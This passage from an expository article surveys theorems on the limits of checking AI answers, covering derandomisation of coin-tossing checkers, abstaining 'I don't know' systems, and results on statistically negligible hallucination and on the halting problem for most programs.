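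A program that doesn't know the margin can still make the chance of error as small as a user likes, though never zero, by sampling in rounds. In each round it looks for a margin half as large as before and accepts half as much risk of error. If it accepts a risk of 0.5% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and so on, the total risk stays within 1%, and a smaller starting risk gives a smaller total. The program stops when one verdict's lead is too large to attribute to chance at the risk accepted for that round. On any input where the checker is right more than half the time, the program will stop with probability 1.

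The count reduces the chance of error to zero because it covers every sequence of coin flips of a given length, and the probability of each is known. In the worked example, 17 of the 32 sequences lead to "correct", which is a property of the checker that further runs cannot change.

### What the rebuilt program costs

The rebuilt program is only slightly longer than the original checker, but it can be far slower. Round t takes 2^t runs. If the total first passes one half in round 50, that round alone takes about 10^15 runs, or nearly 36 years at a million runs a second. Round 300, if it is needed, takes more runs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

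The method is even less practical when the checker is a language model, which picks each token, or word fragment, at random. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens and writes 100 of them before its verdict, there are 10^500 possible texts to count.

The theorem also sets no limit in advance on the number of rounds, though a user can find the number for a particular input by running the program until it stops. But if the checker beats one half only on some collection of inputs, a user who does not know whether an input belongs to it cannot know whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Writing the program takes "very little effort", as Bastounis and colleagues say of their conversion, but running it may take a lot of computation.

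In the 1970s, Gill was interested in a separate question, whether randomness can save time. *On Randomized Computational Models and Complexity Classes* (Antonelli, Dal Lago and Pistone, 2024) traces Gill's model of a coin-tossing machine to the discovery of randomised methods that were faster than any known method without coins. In a 1977 paper, Gill proved that a one-tape machine with coins can recognise the strings of a particular language, similar to the set of palindromes, faster than any one-tape machine without coins. Gill acknowledged that the gain was limited and the problem of no practical interest.

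Tests for prime numbers were a more useful example. A result of "composite" from Michael Rabin's randomised test is always correct, while a result of "prime" has a small chance of error, which the user can control. Mathematicians could always test for primes without coins by trying every possible divisor, but that is very slow for large numbers. Antonelli and colleagues note that a fast test without coins came later.

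Computer scientists call a program fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast programs can solve without coins, and BPP is the class that fast randomised programs can solve with a success probability of at least two thirds on every input. Every problem in P is also in BPP, since a program can ignore its coins, but nobody knows whether every problem in BPP is also in P. Most specialists expect that it is, because they think a fast program could replace the full set of 2^t coin sequences with a much shorter list of well-chosen ones.

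If the margin is only 2^−100, the formula above calls for more than 10^60 runs. This is why the definition of BPP requires two thirds rather than just more than one half. The coin-flip limit holds whether or not P equals BPP, because no program, fast or slow, gives the right verdict on every dosing question.

### The 1956 theorem

The idea of replacing coins with a count is much older than the theorem about AI. In 1956, de Leeuw, Moore, Claude Shannon and a colleague asked in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* whether a machine with a random element can do anything that a machine without one cannot.

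Some machines read a tape of random digits, each of which is 1 with probability p, and print a list as they run. Under the definition Antonelli and colleagues recount, an item belongs to a machine's list if the machine prints it with probability above one half. If p is a computable number, a machine without randomness can provably print the same list.

A checker can be built from two such lists, one of the inputs whose right verdict is "correct" and one of those whose right verdict is "incorrect". If a randomised checker gives the right verdict with probability above one half on every input, randomised machines can produce both lists, so programs without coins can too. A single program without coins can then produce both lists in parallel until its input appears on one of them, and give the verdict for that list.

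The step from "more than half" to certainty was known long before 2024. Bastounis and colleagues combined it with a proof that no perfect checker exists for the dosing problem. They also extended it to problems with several right answers and worked out the limit on the length of the rebuilt program.

*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* gives another form of the 1956 theorem, for a machine that prints an infinite sequence. If the machine prints a particular sequence with positive probability, however small, some program without coins can print that sequence too.

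Here a probability of 1% is enough, despite the special role of one half, because the machine must get the whole infinite sequence right in a single run. Suppose that a particular sequence has probability 1%. The sequences that share its first few digits may have a combined probability of 10%, but this total falls towards 1% as more digits have to match. Once it is below 2%, the chosen sequence has more than half of the remaining probability. A program can store those opening digits and a suitable threshold, then find all the later digits by counting.

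A randomised checker does not usually have a positive chance of being right on every input. If it has a 60% chance of being right on each input and uses fresh tosses every time, its chance of being right on all of the first 100 inputs is 0.6^100, or less than one in 10^22. Over an infinite list of inputs, the chance is zero. The count for a checker therefore has to treat each input separately, which requires a success probability above one half.

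### Coins whose bias no program can compute

All these results require that a program can calculate the probability of each sequence of tosses. With a fair coin this is easy. If the coin's bias is a number that no program can compute, the rebuilt program cannot work out the totals.

*Using Biased Coins as Oracles* (Ord and Kieu, 2004) shows that a machine with such a coin can do things that no ordinary program can. Suppose someone numbers all programs and makes a coin whose probability of heads, written in binary, records which programs halt. Digit n after the point is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. A machine can estimate this probability from the share of heads in many tosses. With enough tosses, it can work out any digit, and so whether the corresponding program halts, with as small a chance of error as the user wants.

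Ord and Kieu prove that 2^(j+2k−2) tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within 2^−k with a chance of error of at most 2^−j. To get within 2^−20 with a chance of error below 1%, k is 20, j is 7, and about 35 trillion tosses are enough. Even then, the 20th binary digit may be uncertain. For example, if the estimate is 0.01111111 and may be off by one sixteenth, the true value could be as low as 0.01101111 or as high as 0.10001111, so even the first digit is uncertain. The machine therefore keeps improving its estimate until both a 0 and a 1 appear after the digit it is computing, so that a small error can no longer change that digit.

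The coin-flip limit does not hold for checkers with this coin. Such a checker could read from the coin's bias whether a search for a difference between the two rates would ever halt, and so be right on each dosing question with probability 99%. Bastounis and colleagues exclude this case by allowing only coins with a computable bias.

Eugene Santos had obtained a similar result for machines with arbitrary probabilities around 1970. Ord and Kieu consider his proof incomplete because it does not explain how to get the individual digits of the bias from approximations of it. They also show that no single coin needs an infinitely precise bias. A machine can toss a new coin each time, with an ordinary fraction as its bias, if the fractions approach the uncomputable number quickly enough. No program could list those fractions, though, so the uncomputable information is now in the choice of coins.

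Ord and Kieu suggest that quantum mechanics may be compatible with methods of this kind. A bias picked at random is almost certain to be uncomputable, because there are far more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are programs. But its digits would not be the answers to the halting problem, or to any other question chosen beforehand. Someone making a coin that answers halting questions would need to know the answers already.

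## Whether a checker must be either certain or guessing

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a checker "either knows with 100% certainty, or has no idea", in which case it does no better than a coin toss. Their theorem supports a claim like this about whole collections of inputs, but not about a checker's chance of being right on a particular input or what a user can know after seeing a verdict.

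### Every input has a checker that gets it right

Under the coin-flip limit, every checker C has an input x on which its success probability, s_C(x), is at most 1/2. The input that defeats a checker depends on the checker. The theorem does not imply that some single input defeats every checker, just as every whole number having a larger one does not imply that some number is larger than all the others.

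No input defeats every checker. If one checker always returns "correct" and another always returns "incorrect", one of them must be right about any given model's answer to any given dosing question, just as with a single halting question. That checker's success probability on that input is 1, even if nobody knows which of the two it is.

The program P from the argument about drug doses defeats one particular checker because P's text contains a copy of that checker. One of the constant checkers is right about P. The defeated checker also becomes right about P once its developer stores the correct verdict in a table, although someone can then build a new program that defeats the repaired version. Bastounis and colleagues note that different AIs will fail on different questions, just as people differ in which problems they cannot solve.

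Their result about explanations reverses this order. Once the axioms are fixed, there are dosing questions, the same for every AI, whose right answer no AI can justify with a correct proof. A checker that approves everything would still be right about a correct answer to one of them with probability 1, although its verdict had no justification and none could be found. A success probability of 1 is therefore not the same as knowledge.

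### What is all or nothing about a collection

The theorem does imply an all-or-nothing result for collections. Suppose that we judge each checker by its lowest success probability on a collection Ω. The best guarantee that any checker can offer there is

v(Ω) = sup_C inf_{x in Ω} s_C(x).

Here "inf" is the lowest success probability of one checker across the collection or, if there is no lowest, the value that its success probabilities approach from above. Similarly, "sup" is the highest guarantee across all checkers or, if there is no highest, the value that the guarantees approach from below.

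A coin toss is right with probability one half on every input, so v(Ω) is at least 1/2. If some checker beats one half on every input in Ω, counting the coin sequences that lead to each answer turns it into a program that is always right on Ω, so v(Ω) is 1. If no checker does, each has an input in Ω on which its success probability is one half or less, so v(Ω) is 1/2. A developer who can guarantee 95% on every input in a collection could therefore, with enough computing time, guarantee 100%.

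For example, a model might answer "it halts" for every program. This is correct for the programs that halt, so a checker that approves every answer is perfect on them. A checker that rejects every answer is perfect on the programs that never halt, so the best guarantee for each group separately is 1. For both groups together, the checker has to tell them apart, and the best guarantee is only 1/2, because a checker that did better than 1/2 on every program could be turned into a program that solves the halting problem.

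### Knowing which collection an input belongs to

A user can go from "always right on a collection" to "knows with 100% certainty" only if they know that the input belongs to the collection. The theorem does not provide this knowledge.

A checker that approves every answer has a success probability of one on correct answers and zero on wrong ones, so it is never at 50/50. A user still learns nothing from its verdict of "correct", because wrong answers get the same verdict.

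A checker rebuilt without coin flips has the same problem. When the count stops, the user knows only which verdict the original checker returns more than half the time. To conclude that this verdict is right, the user also needs to know that the original checker is right more than half the time on this particular input. On inputs where it isn't, the count may produce a wrong verdict or never stop.

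This premise is easy to establish for some collections. A program can recognise a multiplication question by its form, so a developer who has proved that a checker is right with probability above one half on every multiplication question can rely on the rebuilt version for any such question. The collection of programs that halt is harder, because running a program can confirm that it halts but can never confirm that it doesn't.

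### A checker with success probabilities in between

Some checkers are neither certain nor guessing on a given input. Take again the model that answers "it halts" about every program. A randomised checker can test this answer as follows:

1. It tosses a fair coin until the first tails, and calls the number of heads T. The probability that T is at least t is 2^−t.
2. It runs the program in question for T steps, and returns "correct" if the program halts within them.
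3. Otherwise it tosses the coin once more, and returns "correct" on heads and "incorrect" on tails.

Suppose that the program halts at step t. With probability 2^−t the limit is long enough, and the checker sees the program halt. In the remaining cases the final toss gives the right verdict half the time. The success probability is therefore

s = 2^−t + (1 − 2^−t)/2 = 1/2 + 2^−(t+1).

| Program | Success probability |
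|---|---|
| Halts at step 1 | 0.75 |
| Halts at step 2 | 0.625 |
| Halts at step 3 | 0.5625 |
| Halts at step 10 | about 0.5005 |
| Never halts | exactly 0.5 |

The checker beats a coin flip on every program that halts, but is not certain to be right about any of them.

Higher success probabilities are possible too. If the checker instead picks a limit of a million steps with probability 90% and a limit of zero otherwise, it succeeds with probability 95% on every program that halts within a million steps. There are infinitely many such programs, and on each one the checker is "95% sure" in the sense that Bastounis and colleagues discuss. Their theorem rules out only a checker that reaches 95% on every input.

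The "certain or guessing" description fits the individual runs of this checker. Either the program halts during the run, which proves the answer correct, or the checker tosses a coin. A user who could see what happened in a run would have either proof or no evidence. Other randomised checkers can provide evidence that falls short of proof. In the multiplication checker described earlier, passing a test of remainders is evidence that a product is correct, but not proof, because a wrong product can also pass.

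Rebuilding the first version of this checker without coins shows where the certainty comes from. The rebuilt checker goes through the possible coin sequences, adds up the probabilities of those that lead to each verdict, and stops when one total passes one half. For a program that halts at step 10, the total for "correct" climbs towards 0.5005. Ignoring the time taken to run the program, this total is exactly one half after 11 tosses and passes it at 12, when the count covers 4,096 sequences. For a program that never halts, both totals approach one half without reaching it, so the count never ends.

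The rebuilt checker thus returns "correct" if the program halts and otherwise never stops. Running the program with no time limit and returning "correct" if it halts gives the same result. In the example, this takes ten steps instead of thousands of simulated runs. Removing the coins gives certainty about programs that halt, but still gives no verdict on those that don't.

### Answering "I don't know"

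Bastounis and colleagues' remedy is to let the checker abstain by answering "I don't know" instead of giving a verdict. The checker above can abstain instead of making its final coin toss. If the program halts at step 1, the checker then returns "correct" in half of its runs and "I don't know" in the other half. With the final toss, it was right in 75% of its runs and wrong in 25%. Abstaining lowers the share of right verdicts but removes the wrong ones, so "correct" always means that the program halts.

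Bastounis and colleagues call an AI trustworthy if it is never wrong but may say "I don't know". They prove that such an AI exists for the dosing questions in every wording. The AI takes a question and a time limit of M minutes. Within that time, it either says "I know" and gives the right answer with a correct proof, or says "I don't know".

Such an AI could request better and better approximations of the two rates. If the two values returned on request n are more than 2 × 2^−n apart, the rates must differ, so the AI can recommend the faster drug and give the two values as its proof. If it runs out of time first, it gives up.

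Suppose that drug 1 has a rate of 1/2 and drug 2 is slower by 2^−k, a difference that first shows at request k, as in the earlier examples. The AI can then prove the difference at request k + 2. Here 1 stands for "I know" and 0 for "I don't know":

| Rates | After 10 requests | After 22 | After 62 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 2 is slower by 2^−20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug 2 is slower by 2^−60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
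| The rates are equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bastounis and colleagues define an AI's "I don't know" function by the value at which each row settles. It is 1 for a question the AI answers given enough time, and 0 for a question on which it abstains however long it has.

A row can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A function belongs to the class Σ1 if some program can approximate it in this one-sided way, and to the smaller class Δ1 if some program can compute it without provisional values.

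A user can therefore trust "I know" as soon as it appears, but can conclude much less from "I don't know". If the answer is "I don't know" after 1,000 requests, the rates may be equal or may differ by less than 2^−998, and waiting longer would help only if they differ.

The AI abstains for ever only on ties. In a tie, every mixture with the required effect is a right answer, so the AI could not have gone wrong, but it abstains because it cannot prove that there is a tie.

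Every trustworthy AI has an "I don't know" function in Σ1, which one can approximate by running the AI with longer and longer time limits and writing down 1 once it answers "I know". This means, for example, that no trustworthy AI can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If one could, running it alongside the program in question would solve the halting problem, because either the program would halt or the AI would confirm that it never does. A trustworthy AI can still confirm this for some programs, such as one that consists only of an endless loop.

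Being in Σ1 isn't enough. A function that equals 1 for every dosing question is trivial to compute, but no AI answers all of them correctly.

### Why the time limit cannot be removed

An AI that needed no time limit and worked out for itself when to give up would be more convenient, but none can exist for the dosing questions. It would have to always stop, never be wrong, and answer every question that has only one solution, so it would abstain only on ties. Replacing each "I don't know" with a recommendation to use drug 1 alone, which is right in any tie, would then produce a program that answers every dosing question correctly. The argument about drug doses showed that no such program exists.

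A developer can do without an adjustable limit by giving up one of these properties. If the AI searches for as long as necessary, it will never respond to a tie. If the developer fixes the limit at 1,000 requests, the AI will always respond, and its "I don't know" function will even be in Δ1. But it will say "I don't know" to every question whose approximations take longer to separate, even though these questions have a definite answer. With an adjustable limit, a user who gets "I don't know" can decide whether to run a longer search.

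Bastounis and colleagues compare this to how people work. People usually don't know in advance which problems are too hard, and find out by trying for a while and giving up. They also argue that abstention is the strongest form of trust possible. If a perfect checker existed, users could put up with a model that made mistakes, because they would always know when it was wrong. Since none exists, a checker has to be able to answer "I don't know".

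This argument is sound if trust means never being wrong. It does not show that abstaining is always better than accepting a small risk of error. A checker that never errs but abstains on half of all questions may be less useful than one that always answers and is wrong once in a million. Which is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be compared with getting no answer.

For chatbots, Bastounis and colleagues suggest building trustworthy behaviour one kind of question at a time. A user could state in the prompt that a question is about doses, and the chatbot would pass it to the specialised program. The chatbot would then be trustworthy on all dosing questions, though not on others. This works because the prompt identifies the collection the question belongs to. It is easy to see that a question is about two drugs and their rates, even when it is impossible to tell whether the rates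 are tied.

### When people trust a system that abstains

Abstaining can prevent wrong answers, but it leaves questions unanswered. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) study systems that are allowed to abstain, and call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim. For a randomised system, this means that any answer it gives with a probability above zero must be right. A system that is wrong in just 0.0001% of its runs is therefore not accurate, but a system can abstain in 99.9999% of its runs and still be accurate if it is right in the rest.

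The checker with the random time limit is accurate in this sense if it abstains instead of making the final toss. When the program halts at step 10, the checker answers in only about one run in a thousand, but it is never wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan define a system as trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They define it as having human-level reasoning if it has a nonzero chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

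The simplest version of their proof concerns a system A that uses no randomness and always stops. A judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input, and it may answer "don't know". The proof uses a program G that, like q in the usual halting proof, runs A on G's own text. G loops for ever if A answers "well-behaved" and otherwise halts at once.

An accurate A cannot answer "well-behaved", because G would then loop and the answer would be false. So G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore conclude that G is well-behaved, but A can never give that answer.

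If A tosses coins, G cannot rely on a single run of A, because another run might end differently. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore let G take the complete record of one of A's runs as an input. If any run of A on G's text ended in "well-behaved", someone could give G the record of that run, and G would have to return a result different from the one it returns, which is impossible. The probability that A answers "well-behaved" on G's text is therefore zero.

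Panigrahy and Sharan describe the proof as a restatement of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any sufficiently expressive system of axioms leaves some true statements unproved. They add the role of trust. The person's proof that G halts has "A is accurate" as a premise. Someone who doubts the premise cannot complete the proof, and if the premise is false, G may not halt. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to rest on experience rather than proof, so the person's "provably correct" solution may depend on an unproved premise.

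Another AI that assumed A was accurate could reach the same conclusion about G as the person, so the person's advantage also has little to do with being human. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that this second AI would have a troublesome program of its own. They do not claim that people reason better than AI in general.

Abstaining is the remedy on the dosing questions. It also prevents mistakes in Panigrahy and Sharan's setting, but there it leaves the system unable to answer a question that people who trust it can answer. Their main problem is also harder than the dosing questions because it is a version of the halting problem.

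The two results are consistent if A works like the AI with an adjustable time limit. Suppose A runs any program it receives for up to M steps and gives up if the program has not halted. When A runs G, G spends those steps running a copy of A, so A gives up, and G halts shortly after M steps. With a longer limit, A could confirm that this G halts. But the G built for the longer limit would halt just after that limit, so whatever limit the user picks, some program will halt slightly too late for A to confirm it.

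Panigrahy and Sharan show that a similar gap exists for problems of finite size. For any number of steps N, they construct a program that does not halt within N steps if A is accurate. The proof of this is short, but an accurate A without coins needs almost N steps to reach the same answer. If N is a trillion, people who trust A can settle the question in a few lines, while A needs about a trillion steps.

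Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that may be unsure. The share of runs in which such a system answers "halts" must be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. The program may also use randomness, so this probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They call such a system calibrated, although calibration usually concerns groups of answers rather than each input separately.

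To defeat such a system, they construct a program that repeatedly asks it about the program's own text, to estimate whether it answers "halts" in more than half of its runs. If so, the program loops forever, and otherwise it halts. If the system answered "halts" in 60% of its runs, the program would have at most a 1% chance of halting. If it did so in 30%, the chance would be at least 99%. Both cases are far outside the tolerance. If the share were exactly half, the estimate would rarely finish, so the program would rarely halt. The only share that works is zero, and the program then halts with probability at least 99%.

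Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system abstains in every run. Their argument shows only that it never answers "halts", because the tolerance of 0.25 allows an occasional "does not halt". Either way, the system never indicates that this program will almost certainly halt, even though it is allowed to be unsure.

### From the theorem to language models

All these results are about idealised programs, and they may not apply to language models. Bastounis and colleagues argue that their theorem applies to any AI with human-level intelligence, because such an AI cannot set a maximum length for questions. Their example is asking for the last digit of a string 00...01. A person with a scrollbar could answer this however long the string was, so an AI that rejected long strings would fall short of a person. But the person can skip almost all of the string, so the example doesn't show that a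 person, or an AI with human abilities, could work through a dosing question of any length.

Ravikumar (2026) is more cautious in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, which uses the paradox to argue that language models should abstain when unsure. The paper does not apply the theorem to these models directly, because it does not claim that current models reason consistently in the theorem's sense. It treats the theorem as one of three findings that support abstaining.

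The other two findings come from experiments. Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason better made it more likely to call tools it did not have, even when the training consisted of school mathematics with no tools. Suleymanov and colleagues found that when a safety process marked parts of a model's text as sensitive, large models rewrote those parts, while small ones cut so much that the text became useless.

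Ravikumar acknowledges that the causes differ. A model without access to a clock cannot give the current time. A dosing question always has a right answer, but no program finds it in every case. A model that has to avoid sensitive text may be able to work out exactly what it would otherwise have written.

Abstention also means different things in these cases. A language model can estimate the probability that its answer is right and abstain if this falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, even perfectly calibrated estimates would allow up to one in ten of its answers to be wrong. Such a model isn't trustworthy as Bastounis and colleagues use the word, because their AI answers only when it has a proof. Ravikumar distinguishes these two kinds of abstention from each other and from refusing a dangerous request.

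Ravikumar then argues that rewarding abstention in benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient for closing the gap that the theorem identifies. The theorem gives this argument little support. Rewarding a model for declining when its confidence is low would not give it the theorem's "I don't know" function, and a theorem that does not apply to current models cannot show what they need. The experiments are better evidence because they concern language models directly.

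Ravikumar's most specific prediction is that training models to be honest helps when a model detects its own uncertainty, but not when it misclassifies a question as one it can answer. Ravikumar presents this as a claim still to be tested. If training alone, with no change in scoring, brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of abstention, Ravikumar would no longer regard new scoring rules as necessary.

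## The view that errors can be made rare across inputs

A person who asks an AI a few thousand questions does not need it to be right about every question anyone could write. The coin-flip limit rules out a guarantee that covers all inputs, but an AI could be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong on the ones people send it.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They are replying to proofs that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Those proofs use diagonal arguments like the one about drug doses, and in their view cannot explain the mistakes of real chatbots. If a chatbot is wrong often enough to matter, they argue, the fault lies with its training data or its algorithm.

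### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

Suzuki and colleagues treat a model as a program that returns one text for each question and uses no randomness. Each question has a set of acceptable answers, and any other answer counts as a hallucination. They assume only that every question has at least one acceptable answer.

The argument begins with a negative result. Suppose all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and all questions are too. For each question i, the only acceptable answer is a text that none of the first i programs returns. Program 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every question after it. Every other program also fails from some question onwards, whatever its design or training.

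Suzuki and colleagues' positive result concerns a model's hallucination probability, which is the chance that its next answer is unacceptable when questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They prove that one training method can bring this probability as close to zero as a developer likes, given enough examples. The questions in the examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the later questions, and every example must include an acceptable answer. An unlucky set of examples can still leave the probability too high, but more data makes that as unlikely as the developer wants.

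The method is rote learning. The model stores every example, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and returns blank text for any other question. This works because a question common enough to matter will almost certainly appear in a large enough set of examples.

The two results are consistent because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose question i arrives with probability 2^−i. A model that has memorised the answers to the first 20 questions may fail on all the rest, but the chance of getting one of those is 2^−20, or about one in a million. If the acceptable answers are the ones from the negative result, a rote learner is wrong on all but finitely many questions, but its hallucination probability can still be negligible.

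A weakness of this view is the amount of data it requires. The developer must know a limit on how often long questions occur to calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Suppose that questions are written in an alphabet of 27 characters (the letters and a space) and only 0.5% are longer than 20 characters. For a 99% chance of a hallucination probability below 1%, the formula in the proof gives about 10^34 examples. Without a known limit on long questions, some number of examples is still enough, but nobody can calculate it beforehand.

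Suzuki and colleagues show that, for any training method and any fixed number of examples, some choice of acceptable answers and some distribution of questions make the average hallucination probability at least one half. The questions can be spread evenly over at least twice as many possibilities as there are examples, so that the model has never seen at least half of them, and their answers are unrelated to the ones it has seen. Answers to real questions are related, and Suzuki and colleagues say that the huge numbers do not mean real models need that much data. Their theorem shows that a model can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely, but only measurement can show whether a particular chatbot's errors are rare.

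The condition on the distribution is the one most likely to fail in practice for a user. A developer may train a model on questions from one year or country and sell it in another. An attacker can also choose the questions. If the attacker finds one that the model gets wrong and sends it a thousand times, the model is wrong a thousand times, however rare that question was in training.

Suzuki and colleagues defend neglecting rare errors by pointing to Shannon's theory of data compression, in which a code may fail on a vast number of sequences as long as their total probability is small. The comparison is fair for inputs that arrive by chance, but it does not justify neglecting errors on inputs that an opponent selects.

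### From rare wrong answers to rare wrong verdicts

The theorem is about answering questions, but it also applies to checking a fixed model's answers, because it assumes nothing about how the acceptable answers arise. If the right verdict on the model's answer counts as the only acceptable answer to each question, a rote learner trained on questions with their right verdicts becomes a checker with an error rate as low as the developer likes.

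However, someone has to supply the correct verdicts, and no program can do this for every dosing question. If a developer searches each example for a difference between the two rates and gives up after an hour, they will label some near-ties as ties, and the checker will memorise those mistakes.

A low error rate is also a weak guarantee for a checker, because a checker that approves every answer has a low error rate whenever the model is rarely wrong. A useful guarantee has to limit the checker's error rate on wrong answers separately. The theorem can provide this if the developer trains the checker on enough wrong answers, but these are hard to collect from a good model. If the model errs once in a thousand questions, the developer has to examine about a thousand answers to find each wrong one.

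### Halting on most programs

Mathematicians have studied the same idea for problems that no program can solve completely. Jockusch and Schupp (2016), in *Asymptotic Density and the Theory of Computability*, start from the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs such as the dosing problem. Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the algorithm takes exponentially many steps, but companies run it hundreds of times a day without meeting such cases, and it almost always finishes very quickly.

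Some unsolvable problems behave in a similar way. In a puzzle that Emil Post introduced in 1946, a player receives a list of pairs of words and wins by choosing pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the first words joined spell the same text as the second words joined. No program can decide for every list whether the player can win.

Most lists are nevertheless easy. In a winning choice, the two words of the opening pair must start alike, so one must be the beginning of the other. A program can look for such a pair and answer "no" if there is none, as with the list (ab, ba) and (ba, ab). If it finds one, it leaves the question unanswered. For random lists of up to 20 pairs, with words of up to 20 letters, Jockusch and Schupp's bound puts the chance of this below one in a thousand. The chance falls towards zero as the lists and words get longer.

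Jockusch and Schupp distinguish a program that is never wrong and almost always answers from one that always answers and is almost always right. Neither kind of success guarantees the other. The first corresponds to an AI that sometimes abstains, and the second to the low error rate that Suzuki and colleagues have in mind.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) prove in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that even the halting problem can be easy in this sense. They use Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. They count all programs with n states equally and show that a fast algorithm can decide whether a program halts for a share of them that approaches 100% as n grows.

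The algorithm runs a program for at most n steps and checks whether it halts, or tries to move off the left end of the tape, before it repeats a state. This nearly always happens for a random program with many states, because its first steps almost always lead to new states, and the rule for a new state is as likely to move the machine left as right. The machine therefore moves much like a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape, and such a walk eventually goes off that end with probability 1. When the machine does so, the computation ends, and Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting.

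The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on the programs people write, because a typical program in this count just runs off its tape. The proof fails for machines whose tapes are endless in both directions. For those machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could decide halting only for programs that contain no instruction to halt, which make up about 13.5% of the total when n is large. In 2015 it was still an open question whether halting could be decided for almost all programs on those machines.

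### Why the way of counting decides the outcome

The meaning of "most programs" depends on how programs are written and counted. Hamkins and Miasnikov give the example of C++, a common programming language in which far more texts contain a syntax error than not. If every text counts as a program, and one with a syntax error counts as doing nothing, then almost every program is trivial, and a checker that recognises syntax errors is right about nearly all of them.

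Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, makes the same point with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A text whose first half consists of spaces runs as an ordinary C++ program, and any other text halts immediately. The language can express every C++ program, yet a tester can decide whether almost every text halts just by counting spaces. Valmari calls this an anomaly that determines the result.

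Other languages give the opposite outcome. Call two programs equivalent if they halt on exactly the same inputs, and suppose that each program's equivalents make up at least some fixed share of all long programs. Given a tester that always answers, let D be the program from the usual halting proof, which does the opposite of the tester's verdict on the program it receives. Take any program E equivalent to D. If the verdict is that E halts on its own text, D loops on that text, so E does too. If the verdict is that E loops, D halts on that text, and so does E. The tester is therefore wrong about every equivalent of D, and its error share among long programs is at least the share of those equivalents.

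That share can be tiny. Suppose a language has 100 symbols and the computer ignores everything after the end of the program proper. If D has 1,000 characters, the programs that consist of D followed by ignored text may make up as little as one in 10^2000 of all programs. The claim that the error share does not vanish is then true but has no practical importance.

Even in one language, the outcome can depend on the exact question. Valmari shows that, for this language, testers can get as close to 100% correct as desired if the question is whether a program halts with no input. A long text usually consists of a fairly short program and a lot of ignored text, so a table of short programs covers most cases. If the question is whether a program halts when given its own text, the ignored text is also part of the input and can affect the result. Every tester's error share then stays above some positive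 bound at infinitely many lengths, and the same bound applies to all testers.

*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* looks for results that depend less on such details. In it, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) consider "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. They prove that, in such a language, the share of programs on which any given algorithm fails to solve the halting problem cannot approach zero, even if only selected program lengths are counted.

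Their proof uses the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs until H of them had halted, collect their outputs, and print a text that none of them prints. Describing H therefore takes about n bits, since a much shorter description would give a program of up to n bits that prints that text. An algorithm with few errors would shorten the description. If it erred on one program in a thousand, counting its "halts" verdicts would give H to within about a thousandth of the total number of programs, which saves about ten bits. Fewer errors would save more bits, so the error share cannot fall below some level.

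Coin tosses do not remove this limit, because a program can add up the probabilities of a randomised algorithm's "halts" verdicts, and the sum approximates H just as well. But Bienvenu and colleagues also find that an algorithm that tosses its coins once and uses the same results for all inputs has a positive chance of bringing its share of errors as close to zero as desired at certain input lengths. No algorithm without coins achieves this. The favourable lengths depend on the tosses, so the advantage disappears when the error share at any given length is averaged over all possible tosses.

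### More than half of every batch

A guarantee can cover a share of the inputs without assuming that they are drawn at random. In 1960, Gene Rose defined a kind of program that answers n different questions at once and must get at least m right. According to *Frequency computations and the cardinality theorem* (1992), John Myhill asked whether such a program could exist for an uncomputable problem when m is close to n. Trakhtenbrot (1963), in *О частотном вычислении функций* ("On the frequency computation of functions"), showed that a problem is computable if a program that makes no random choices gets more than half of every batch of n different questions right.

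*Regular Frequency Computations* (Austinat, Diekert and colleagues, 2000) proves a version for very simple machines, and the argument also works for ordinary programs that answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose a program answers questions in batches of three and gets at least two right in each batch. To answer two questions a and b, one can add a third question and look for a case in which its answer is wrong. The other two answers must then be right.

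The difficulty is to recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Here is how four batches can reveal it:

| Batch | Answers |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes, no, yes |
| a, b, d | yes, no, no |
| a, b, e | yes, no, yes |
| c, d, e | no, yes, yes |

The first three batches give "yes, no, yes" for c, d and e, while the last gives "no, yes, yes". They disagree on c and d, and the last batch contains at most one mistake, so at least one of the earlier answers to c and d was wrong. The batch with that wrong answer had the right answers to a and b. The first three batches all gave the same answers to a and b, so it does not matter which of them contained the mistake.

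A program can search for questions c, d and e that produce such a pattern. If infinitely many third questions get a wrong answer alongside a and b, any three of them produce it, because the last batch must get at least two of them right and will therefore disagree with the earlier answers at least twice. If only finitely many do, a simpler program can keep a and b fixed, ask every other question as the third in the batch, and store the correct answers to the exceptions in a table. In either case, some program answers every question correctly.

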